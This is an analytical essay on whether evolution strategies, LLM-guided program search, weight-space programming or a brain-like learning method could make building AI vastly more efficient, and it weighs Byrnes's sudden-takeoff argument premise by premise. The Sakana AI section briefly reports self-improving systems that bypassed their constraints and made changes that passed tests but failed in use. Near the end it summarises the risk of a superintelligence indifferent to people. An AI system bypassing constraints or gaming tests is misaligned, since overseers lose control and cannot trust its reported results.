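With r = 1, a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights needs 8,192 random numbers per copy instead of 16.8 million. All copies can share the calculation Wx, and each adds its own small correction. This made training about a hundred times faster than an ordinary evolution strategy with a large population. The combined update isn't restricted in the same way, because it sums many different disturbances.

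The shortcut adds very little noise. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that for a table of m by n weights and a locally linear reward, the expected squared error, relative to the squared size of the gradient, is

[mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1)/r] / N.

For a 4,096-by-4,096 table with r = 1, the last term adds 0.098%. The first term, which grows with the number of weights, is the same as in the ordinary method, so EGGROLL makes each copy more efficient to run but no more informative.

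Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL with GRPO on RWKV-7, a 1.5-billion-weight model. Given the same hardware and time, EGGROLL reached 35% on Countdown and GRPO reached 23%. RWKV-7 suits EGGROLL unusually well because its fixed-size memory leaves room to run many copies at once. On Qwen models, which use standard attention, the two methods performed about equally.

Kaya and Hashemi made EGGROLL faster by testing each disturbance once instead of in both directions. In the same training time, the accuracy of an 8-billion-weight model on school mathematics problems rose from 65.9% to 80.0%, and that of a 14-billion-weight model from 71.2% to 79.1%. The gain came from making more updates in that time. When both versions ran the same number of evaluations, the new one halved the error in the gradient estimate but scored about the same. They compared the new version only with EGGROLL, so the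 results don't show that evolution beats reinforcement learning.

All of these fine-tuning experiments start from a pretrained model, which makes the search much easier. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that, on some tasks, most random changes to a pretrained model's weights improve its accuracy. Starting from random weights is a harder test of whether evolution can replace backpropagation.

Sarkar and colleagues also used evolution to train a small language model from scratch, with up to 1,048,576 copies per step. The model used only 8-bit integers, which make ordinary gradient training difficult. It reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte. A Transformer with the same number of layers and the same width, trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step, did worse at 3.58. But evolution took about 180 times as many GPU hours, and the Transformer was trained with plain gradient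 descent instead of a stronger standard method such as AdamW. The experiment shows that evolution can pretrain a language model and that much more computation can partly make up for limited data, but it is evidence against a saving in computation.

### Language models that write the variations

A language model can propose changes that are much more likely to work than random ones. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a person provides a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator that scores new programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a loop in which a language model modifies some of the better programs and the evaluator runs the new versions. AlphaEvolve preserves variety by keeping separate populations or a MAP-Elites grid, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

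*ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that tries to find good programs in fewer attempts. To do this, the system balances promising parent programs against less explored ones, rejects new programs that are too similar to old ones, and learns which of several language models to call.

GEPA evolves prompts, the instructions given to a language model, rather than programs. It runs a prompt on a few tasks, has a language model read the transcripts and diagnose the mistakes, and rewrites the prompt. It preserves variety by keeping prompts that do best on at least one example. RHO, which writes robot policies as code, extends this method.

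The Darwin Gödel Machine applies evolution to coding agents, which are language models with software for reading, editing and testing code. It selects an agent from an archive, has the agent modify its own software, tests the result on programming tasks and adds working versions to the archive. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposed Gödel machine, but it relies on tests, whereas Schmidhuber's machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement.

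| System | Size of the search | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | thousands of programs per problem | multiplied 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications | 49 with the best earlier general method |
| ShinkaEvolve | 150 programs | packed 26 circles into a square slightly better | AlphaEvolve's packing |
| GEPA | as few as about 700 attempts at tasks | 6% better on average over six tasks | GRPO with 24,000 attempts |
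| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 rounds of self-modification | solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a software test | 20% for the first agent |

The costs are harder to compare. A single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published the cost of a typical AlphaEvolve run. Expert labor adds to the cost of computing. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that subject experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The efficiency claims for GEPA and ShinkaEvolve are based on the number of attempts or programs, which leaves out the training of the language models.

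#### Are the savings due to evolution?

GEPA's advantage over GRPO may come from getting more information out of each attempt. If the reward is only success or failure, GRPO gets at most one bit per attempt, while GEPA can use the error message and the reasoning that led to it. *GEPA* (2025) reports needing up to 35 times fewer attempts, which is the best case, not the average. GEPA changes only the prompt, which may limit how far it can improve a model that lacks the underlying skill.

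ShinkaEvolve's figure of 150 is weaker evidence. The radii in its circle packing added up to about 0.0001 more than in AlphaEvolve's, and the two systems used different language models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compared three open systems with the same settings and budgets. Its own system beat ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of nine problems.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares evolutionary systems with two simpler methods: asking a language model for many independent programs, and asking it for programs in sequence, each taking earlier ones into account. In all four domains, at least one of these methods matched or beat the evolutionary system at the same budget. Much of the evolutionary systems' performance may therefore come from the language model and the evaluator.

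Other experiments suggest that the language model isn't always the efficient part either. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) reports that, on mathematical problems, tuning the numerical settings of one program from the middle of a run often matched the run's final result. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) reports that, in a search for quantum error-correcting codes, an ordinary genetic algorithm beat a language model by 47% on the total number of protected qubits, with 14,000 evaluations instead of 213,000. But the language model's best code scored 12.0 on a broader measure of quality, while codes from another genetic algorithm reached at most 4.0. A language model can be better for finding a new design, even where random variation is better for adjusting numbers within a known one.

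The Darwin Gödel Machine has better evidence that an archive helps, since a version that built only on its latest agent did worse. Its developers kept the underlying language model fixed, so the improvement from 20% to 50% came from better software around it. But newer language models have since passed 50% with very simple software, which suggests that improving the model can make much of the evolved software unnecessary.

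### The computation that evolution used

Biological evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence without a designer, and it was extraordinarily expensive. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, estimated the cost at about 10^41 operations. The estimate multiplies three quantities:

- about 10^21 animals with nervous systems alive at any time, most of them as small as nematode worms
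- about 10^4 operations per second in an average nervous system
- about a billion years, or 3 × 10^16 seconds, from early nervous systems to humans.

The total is about 10^15 times the computation in a training run of 10^26 operations. Even if a repeat of evolution were a billion times as efficient as the original, it would still take as much computation as a million such runs.

The estimate could be too low or too high. It could be too low because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings. Intelligence may also have evolved by luck, since only a planet where it evolved has anyone to make the estimate. It could be too high because engineers could select directly for intelligence, which was not a goal of evolution. Cotra gave this estimate a tenth of the weight in the forecast.

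Advocates reply that nobody needs to repeat evolution with blind mutations. Hughes and colleagues argue that language models have learned human ideas of what is interesting, so they can generate sensible variations and identify which results are worth pursuing. Google DeepMind provided some evidence for a large reduction in search when it reported that AlphaEvolve needed thousands of samples where its predecessor, FunSearch, had needed millions. The systems also differed in other ways, but even if learned variation accounts for the entire thousandfold reduction, that is only three of the fifteen orders of magnitude.

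That comparison is somewhat unfair to the advocates, because a search that starts with a language model has a large head start over one that starts from worms. But that head start comes from large-scale deep learning, so the total should include the compute used to train the model. Learned variation makes evolution much more practical, but also less of an alternative to large-scale deep learning.

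### Whether superhuman AI needs open-endedness

Hughes and colleagues present the strongest argument for including open-endedness somewhere in the system. To be useful, a superhuman AI would have to keep making discoveries that people find both new and understandable, which would make it open-ended by their definition. They doubt that training on ever larger fixed datasets will produce this ability, because an open-ended system must generate ideas, test them and choose what to learn next.

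The first half of this argument is convincing, but it describes what a superhuman AI would do, not how to build one. Reinforcement learning already lets models generate and test solutions, and the AI that solved a Millennium Prize problem in October 2026 discovered something no mathematician knew. That result weakens the case that new discoveries require abandoning fixed goals, although one discovery doesn't prove that a system can keep making them, and mathematics has unusually reliable checks. In any case, Hughes and colleagues want to combine large models with open-ended search, not replace them.

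AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, GEPA and the Darwin Gödel Machine all search on top of language models that developers trained by backpropagation. They also optimize for metrics that people chose, so they are only partly open-ended. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine can't change its own rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents, according to *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025). *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a later system, Hyperagents, that can also edit its procedure for self-modification. EGGROLL does replace backpropagation as the learning rule, but its only pretraining result needed far more computation.

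### Sakana AI's programme

Sakana AI is the company most closely identified with evolutionary methods. In June 2026 it announced a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves the AI development process. The laboratory aims to build the most sample-efficient system of this kind, on computing budgets that a country such as Japan could afford. The announcement cites ShinkaEvolve's use of 150 samples on circle packing as evidence, but saving samples on that problem is weak evidence about the cost of developing a leading model. The company also acknowledges that its systems have bypassed their constraints and made changes to themselves that passed tests but failed in use.

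A second team, the Frontier Intelligence Group, looks for alternatives to scaling up Transformers. Sakana AI (2026) says the group's projects include a form of predictive coding that can train networks with 1,000 layers, and software that lets graphics cards take advantage of inactive neurons. Like Javed, the group accepts that a new approach may perform worse at first, and it lets its researchers work without pressure to raise benchmark scores.

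The company's chief executive, David Ha, argues that intelligence arises from scarcity. At a symposium in October, he described evolving a two-legged robot's body along with its controller. When the search had to minimise size and energy use, it produced a small robot that walked like an insect. Without those constraints, it produced a giant robot with no brain that reached the goal by falling over. The example supports the idea that constraints matter, but it also shows how much the result depends on what people choose to reward.

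At the same event, Sakana AI announced that it would pretrain its own series of language models. It plans to release the first, a small model provisionally named Sawara Small, in spring 2027 (Sakana AI, 2026).

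## Could a successor be a thousand times more efficient? The argument premise by premise

No candidate so far has made building a general AI system a thousand times more efficient. Some researchers expect a gain of that size anyway, from a method that nobody has found yet. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, makes the most detailed case. Byrnes believes the brain has a fairly simple core of intelligence that language models lack, and that their developers make up for it with enormous amounts of computation and engineering. He expects that once somebody finds this core, a machine will learn from random weights to human ability with a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022.

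Byrnes compares against GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so the forecast is 2 × 10^22 operations, 5,000 times fewer than the 10^26 used in today's largest runs. Byrnes speaks of a single gaming graphics card but thinks researchers would use something like ten H100s, which would need a little over three weeks at full speed. A commenter on the post estimates that 3 × 10^23 operations cost roughly $200,000. At that rate, the run would cost about $13,000.

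### Six premises

Byrnes doesn't present the case as a list, but it depends on six claims:

1. Present methods are far from the limit of efficiency.
2. The gap comes mainly from the learning method, and not from data, hardware or inherited structure.
3. Some alternative that people can build captures most of the gap.
4. Its advantage holds at the scale of the most capable systems.
5. Large-scale deep learning can't absorb the advantage.
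6. A small group can find the method and develop it quickly.

If the first four premises are true, a vastly more efficient way to build AI is possible. Byrnes also needs the last two to conclude that it would arrive suddenly.

### What the brain proves

People are the best evidence that present methods are far from the limit. Byrnes describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as about 100 million repeating units that run more or less the same learning algorithm from a random start. The instructions for building it have to fit in a small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people. Yet people used it to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which it evolved for.

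The history of AI supports the same premise. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The blog post *there is no hard takeoff* (2023) objects that one group never finds a single enormous trick, just as nobody owns a steam engine 10^20 times better than everyone else's. That is a good reason to doubt unlimited gains, but a thousandfold gain is far smaller than 10^20, and nobody has derived a limit on the efficiency of learning as physicists have for engines.

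Whether the gap comes from the learning method is much less certain, and the brain's low energy use can't settle it. Suppose a developer performs 10^26 operations on H100s that each draw 700 watts and complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run takes about 49 million kilowatt-hours. A 20-watt brain uses about 5,300 in 30 years, or 9,200 times less. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* puts the brain's computation over those 30 years at between 10^23 and 10^25 operations, and the 9,200 divides differently depending on which figure is right:

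| Brain's operations in 30 years | Fewer operations than the training run | Less energy per operation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 1,000 times | 9 times |
| 10^24 | 100 times | 90 times |
| 10^25 | 10 times | 900 times |

Only the savings in the middle column could come from a better learning method. The savings in the right-hand column come from better hardware, so a new algorithm on an old chip wouldn't provide them. Byrnes's forecast of 2 × 10^22 is a fifth of the lowest of these estimates because it rests on Byrnes's own view of what the brain computes. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* also points out that the brain moves about one byte per operation, while a graphics card can perform 100 to 1,000 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. A brain-like method might therefore run much more slowly on a gaming card than its operation count suggests.

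The data comparison is just as hard to interpret. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, and a leading language model trains on at least 100,000 times as many tokens. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026) argues that most of this gap disappears because the child also sees and touches the things that words refer to and starts with structure supplied by evolution. It describes a 2018 experiment in which people finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but needed more than 20 minutes when the researchers disguised objects such as ladders and monsters.

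Byrnes replies in the comments that sight and hearing supply more than 99.5% of the brain's sensory data, yet deafblind people are about as capable as anyone else where those senses aren't directly relevant. Byrnes's other reply, about driving, is harder to answer. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has years of experience to draw on, so comparing those hours with a self-driving company's data is unfair. But no general learning system today can spend the equivalent of 18 years on virtual worlds, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The post's author concedes much of this gap, giving a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That system would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's present car computers.

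Deep learning has closed some gaps in data efficiency by using more computation. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that beat human scores on a set of Atari games after 100,000 steps, about two hours of play, and larger networks were central to the result. So a difference in data efficiency doesn't imply a matching difference in computation.

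Evolution's contribution is the hardest part to measure. The genome is too small to encode much knowledge of the world, which supports Byrnes's argument. But it can encode strong biases about what to learn, much as a small language of objects and rotations makes ARC-AGI puzzles easier. Anyone trying to match the brain's efficiency may have to find those biases too, and evolution used enormous resources to find them.

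### An alternative that people can build

The brain shows that an efficient learner exists, but nobody knows its design. Byrnes acknowledges that theories of the cortex differ on what its six or so layers do, and that simulations based on those theories are unimpressive toys.

Byrnes considers the objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes concedes that large, sudden and overdue breakthroughs are rare, but argues that they happen. Nobody put wheels on suitcases for decades, and the Riemann hypothesis remained open despite a $1 million prize. The Riemann example now supports both sides, because mathematicians had missed a proof for more than 160 years, but present-day AI helped to find it in November 2026.

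Another commenter on Byrnes's post argues that several newer architectures, including Mamba and RWKV, match the Transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. This is good evidence against large savings from architecture alone, but little evidence against savings from a new objective or learning rule, because all these networks learn by backpropagation, mostly from text.

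Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* gives a more general reason for doubt. Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped at first but later limited progress. General methods that could use more computation, mainly search and learning, overtook these programs.

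Sutton's lesson counts heavily against many of the efficiency results for rival methods. AlexNot's pattern matchers, the Tufts robot's symbolic planning and AXIOM's assumption that the world consists of simple objects all save data or computation because people supplied part of the answer. But Sutton thinks language models also depend on human knowledge, in the form of text, and he expects a method that learns from its own experience to overtake them. The alternative Byrnes has in mind is consistent with the lesson, because it is a general learning algorithm with little built in. The lesson therefore rules out few possible successors, but it means that a narrow, hand-built success is not a sign that one is near.

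### Constant gains and better exponents

If a new method can match the old one with a thousandth of the computation at every scale, its advantage is a constant factor. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, a developer who gives the new method as much computation as the old one used will lower the reducible error by 29%. The old method would need a thousand times more computation to achieve the same reduction, but it isn't obvious that this would be enough for superintelligence.

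A larger exponent gives a challenger a lead that grows with compute, but to go from no lead at 10^20 operations to a thousandfold lead at 10^26, the challenger needs an exponent twice the incumbent's. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, switching from the LSTM to the Transformer raised the exponent by 39%. Another 39% increase would produce a lead of about 48 times over those six orders of magnitude.

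Such switches are rare but important. According to MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the same research, most of the innovations tested gave small gains that stayed the same at every scale. Together, these gains made up less than 10% of the estimated total. The few innovations whose gains grow with scale made up most of the rest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a later post by Byrnes, names only two of these, the Transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between network size and amount of training text.

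Byrnes can avoid part of this difficulty, because developers of a method that reached human ability for $13,000 could show the result instead of extrapolating. But thousands of research groups could afford that experiment, which makes the lack of any such result more surprising. The candidates measured at several sizes offer little support for extrapolation. The small text JEPA's lead widened with scale, but only on a test of how similarly text and image models group things. Forward-forward fell further behind backpropagation as photographs became harder to classify.

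### What deep learning has already absorbed

Developers of large-scale deep learning have long taken up useful ideas. Some of the ideas below arose within the field and others came from rival traditions, but in every case developers adopted the part that saved work and kept training with backpropagation.

| Candidate | What conventional systems already use | What they haven't adopted |
|---|---|---|
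| Program synthesis | models that write, run and correct code | programs in place of weights |
| Neurosymbolic systems | proof checkers that score answers during training | rules as the main store of knowledge |
| JEPA world models | JEPA video encoders joined to language models, in research systems | predicted representations as the main objective |
| Brain-inspired rules and chips | low precision, sparse activity, memory of fixed size | local rules for lasting weights, spikes |
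| Open-ended evolution | evolutionary search over programs and prompts | evolution in place of backpropagation |

Large-scale deep learning can quickly absorb valuable efficiency improvements. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* compares the final training runs of two large models. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, while Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on more powerful H100s. Epoch AI credits DeepSeek-V3's savings to compressed attention, low-precision arithmetic and a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token.

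Deep learning is also becoming more efficient. Earlier work found that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16- to 60-fold annual fall for models that catch up with an existing level of ability. A reply on the forum LessWrong attributes most of the difference to a few unusually inefficient models, such as Grok 3, and the earlier estimate is probably more accurate for frontier models. Even at threefold a year, a rival that did not improve would lose a thousandfold lead in a little over six years, and at sixtyfold it would lose that lead in 20 months.

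Byrnes doesn't think deep learning can adopt the brain's method. AI researchers already know the brain's other methods, such as learning from the difference between expected and actual reward, and use them where they help. That leaves the cortex's method, which Byrnes doubts anyone can add to a language model. Byrnes also expects imitation to get in the way. A language model that sees a phrase in some context becomes more likely to produce it there. A person who hears something puzzling asks what it means, and a reflex to repeat it would hinder understanding.

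Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the main reply to the post, argues that nearly every method allows some mixture of imitation and trial and error. A brain-like system would probably do better with 10^26 operations' worth of imitation added, even though brains work without it. An early, inefficient version might also be useful in combination with a language model, in which case the new method would become part of the existing trend before it was good enough to depart from it.

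Greenblatt's argument doesn't depend on merging the two methods, because the companies that build language models have the chips, engineers and money to switch. One commenter on *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* notes that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers became central to every leading model within one year, 2025. The premise that rules out absorption has the weakest support of the six. It could hold if the new method were developed in secret within a few months, but then it would depend entirely on the claim about speed.

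### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* challenges the idea that good methods get absorbed at all. It argues that a research idea often wins because it suits the chips and software of its day rather than because it is better than the alternatives. For example, researchers had worked out backpropagation by the 1980s, but deep neural networks became practical only when graphics cards, designed for video games, turned out to be good at multiplying matrices. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics cards.

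Chipmakers now design for matrix multiplication, so an idea that needs something else is at a greater disadvantage than it would have been in 2012. Spiking networks are the clearest example, but their saving was less than twofold even on the most favourable hardware that Yan and colleagues considered.

Hooker's argument helps explain how a much better method could go unnoticed, but it fits badly with the rest of Byrnes's case. The hardware lottery doesn't explain why researchers would overlook a method that runs well on a gaming card. A method that did lose the lottery needs new chips, which take years and large factories to produce, so a small group couldn't develop it quickly or in secret.

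### Thirty person-years

Byrnes thinks finding the method will probably take 5 to 25 years. Once it does anything impressive that language models can't, he expects superintelligence to take another 0 to 30 person-years of work, and at most about two calendar years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario for language models, assumes millions of person-years for the same progress.

Byrnes's main reason is that intelligence has a simple core, which would leave little to invent once researchers had found it. Byrnes adds several supporting arguments. Language models became useful early because they imitate human text, whereas a system that learns for itself has to build its understanding from nothing. By the time such a system reaches human level, its learning algorithm already works, and more training may carry it much further, as happened with DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero. Neuroscientists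 have also published some 100,000 detailed papers that would suddenly become useful to anyone who understood the brain's method in outline. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer, amount to less than tenfold. Byrnes infers that researchers approach a method's limit soon after they start using it, though the post calls such analogies weak evidence.

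Greenblatt replies that the essentials of a language model would also fit in a 30-page guide, but took many years of research to get right. AlphaZero's example is also less dramatic than it sounds, since by Greenblatt's estimate, going from a skilled Go player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. Another commenter points out that evolution works by small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of parts that were each useful when they appeared, and there could be 20 of them, each hard to discover. A third commenter disagrees, because someone copying a modern steam engine piece by piece may find that nothing works until the last piece is in place.

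The case for slower development seems stronger. Byrnes's estimate rests mainly on the simplicity of the core, but a method with a simple core can take years to develop, as language models did. Byrnes also can't see what would slow the work down, but unforeseen obstacles are common in engineering.

### Automated researchers

AI systems that do research could shorten the search for a successor and its development. The AI newsletter Latent Space tested GPT-6 Astra on more than 20 billion tokens of practical work and calls it a fully capable AI engineer. It helps choose and train models, labels data, reads logs and directs other agents. Testing a neglected idea used to require a researcher willing to risk years on it, but now someone can ask a model to build a working version, tune it properly and compare it with a strong baseline. At $13,000 a run, $1 million would pay for 75 trials at the size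 Byrnes has in mind.

Trials at the frontier remain expensive, however little the researcher costs. At the same price per operation, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $67 million. Because the best method at a small scale may not be the best at a large one, somebody has to decide which disappointing small-scale results to test at a larger scale. That judgement is hard to train, because a program that scores finished networks can't score a guess about what one would do with a million times more computation. METR's evidence that AI is speeding up work at Anthropic also comes from well-scoped tasks, where the researcher has already chosen the question.

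Byrnes predicted that language models would help with research about as much as ordinary research software does. That already looks too low, given the mathematics AI has produced since. Byrnes also argues that a new paradigm would be just as dangerous if language models discovered it. But automated researchers improve the current paradigm too, and the companies that have the most of them build language models. Automated researchers make it more likely that someone finds a successor, but less likely that a small outside group does.

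### Weight-space programming

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra read, edit and write the weights of other networks without gradient descent. They predict that language models that reason about weights will soon replace today's optimisers.

Astra's best-known experiment used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often gets stuck repeating itself. Astra traced the problem to a pattern produced by two of the model's layers and removed it by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematical problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that the share of answers cut off at the length limit fell from 93% to 33%, so the edit let the model finish more answers but didn't add mathematical skill. Astra could hardly improve a similar model that seldom looped.

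Astra also wrote small game-playing networks from scratch, in one reply and without practice. The researchers compared them with networks trained for 500 million steps using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

| Game | Score of Astra's network | Score of trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 25.3 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 55.2 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 88.9 |

On a small Go board, Astra's network won 26 to 43% of its games against a trained network of the same size. It won 70 to 79% when Astra could run the network 50 times while writing it.

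These are real abilities, but Astra didn't learn the games through the weights. As Maier explains, it designed a program, such as "work out where the ball will land and move the paddle there", and then translated the program into weights. The method is therefore a form of program synthesis that outputs weights instead of ordinary code. The obvious comparison would be with the same program written as ordinary code, but none is given.

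Reading weights is also less remarkable than it first appeared. Astra recognised which game a network played, but *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026) shows that three lines of code turn the weights into a picture from which a person could guess most of the answers. Willison got a much smaller model to do one of the reading tasks in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (2026).

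#### A return to the 1990s

*Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (Toumbourou, 2026) examines what a language model builds when it can't use training. Claude Fable 5.2 had to set all 5,994 weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits. It had 50 attempts, and after each one it saw the loss and which digits the network confused. The rules forbade fitting, regression and search, but allowed filters and templates drawn by hand.

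Three runs reached 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2% on new images. Claude began with line detectors at four angles and hand-drawn templates of the digits. In two runs it added detectors for loops and corners, and in the third for the ends of strokes. Later it spent many attempts measuring how often each feature occurred and built its classifier from the measurements. Engineers recognised digits this way before deep learning, when accuracy depended on the designer's choice of features and every new problem required new ones. Toumbourou finds something very similar in Astra's Go network. The rules banned gradients, which pushed Claude towards hand-made features, so the runs show what methods remain without gradients but not whether Claude would choose them freely.

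The accuracy was about what ordinary gradient training reaches after 50 steps. At 128 images per step, that training takes about 12 billion operations, fewer than Llama-3.1-8b needs to produce one token, whereas Claude wrote and revised whole programs to get the same result. *The Bitter Lesson* predicts that designed features like these will lose to learned ones as problems grow. One reason for that prediction is that human designers were scarce, and language models weaken it because they can redesign features for every new problem. The other reason, that no human or machine can write down what a language model knows about language, still applies.

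A hybrid avoids that problem. Kim (2026), in *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, had a language model write a program that turns statistics from 31.8 billion tokens of text into large tables. Gradient descent then trained a network of 103 million weights on top of the tables. Its perplexity was 46.4, compared with 52.1 for a network without tables, which is about the improvement expected from a network 1.5 times as large. The two systems are the same size only if the tables are excluded, and the tables take up over 97% of the hybrid's storage. Kim could also add 10,000 facts one after another without training. The system then answered 99.9% of questions about them correctly and left 98.2% of unrelated answers unchanged, which makes it a promising way to update knowledge, though not yet to learn skills.

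Weight-space programming has so far produced small networks and repairs that need little compute. It also depends on a language model trained by backpropagation at enormous cost, so it is closer to a new tool for large-scale deep learning than to a successor.

### What follows for the speed of progress

If all six premises hold, a small group would go from an obscure research project to superintelligence in two years or less. Byrnes thinks the group might never release an intermediate product, since its engineers would gain more by improving the system than by selling it. He estimates that tens of thousands of groups would have enough computing power to repeat the result, so limits on large data centres would do little to stop them. *Foom & Doom 2*, his companion post, argues that without a further conceptual breakthrough such a system would pursue its goals with no concern for people, which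 makes the short warning important.

If only the first four premises hold, a thousandfold better method exists and works at scale, but existing developers adopt it over several years. A thousandfold gain spread over five years is a factor of four a year. Multiplied by the usual threefold gain, that makes twelvefold a year. Progress would be extremely fast by past standards, but there would be products, public attention and time to respond. The companies with the largest data centres would also benefit most. Forethought argues that government rules restricting algorithms but not computation would probably fail, because many past improvements helped more at larger scale. Restricting computation would work better in this case than in Byrnes's, where it would hardly work at all.

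The sudden jump is less likely than the gradual one because it requires all the same premises and more. If each premise has a 70% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the first four together have a 24% chance and all six have a 12% chance. The 70% figure is only an illustration, and it seems generous for the premises about absorption and speed.

Byrnes is in a minority among AI safety researchers, most of whom expect language models to develop fairly smoothly into superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky also long predicted a sudden jump, but relied more on AI that improves itself, which Byrnes considers unnecessary for one. Paul Christiano, by contrast, has argued that weaker but useful versions of any powerful technology come first, and expects world output to double over four years before it ever doubles in one. Greenblatt applies this argument to new paradigms, and expects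 that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a far larger cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research.

Greenblatt and Byrnes make different predictions about how a brain-like method would first appear. Greenblatt would expect an expensive system in a large data centre, good at some things and poor at others. Byrnes expects the method to look like a niche research topic until shortly before it succeeds, so a lack of early successes is only weak evidence against Byrnes's view and no evidence for it.
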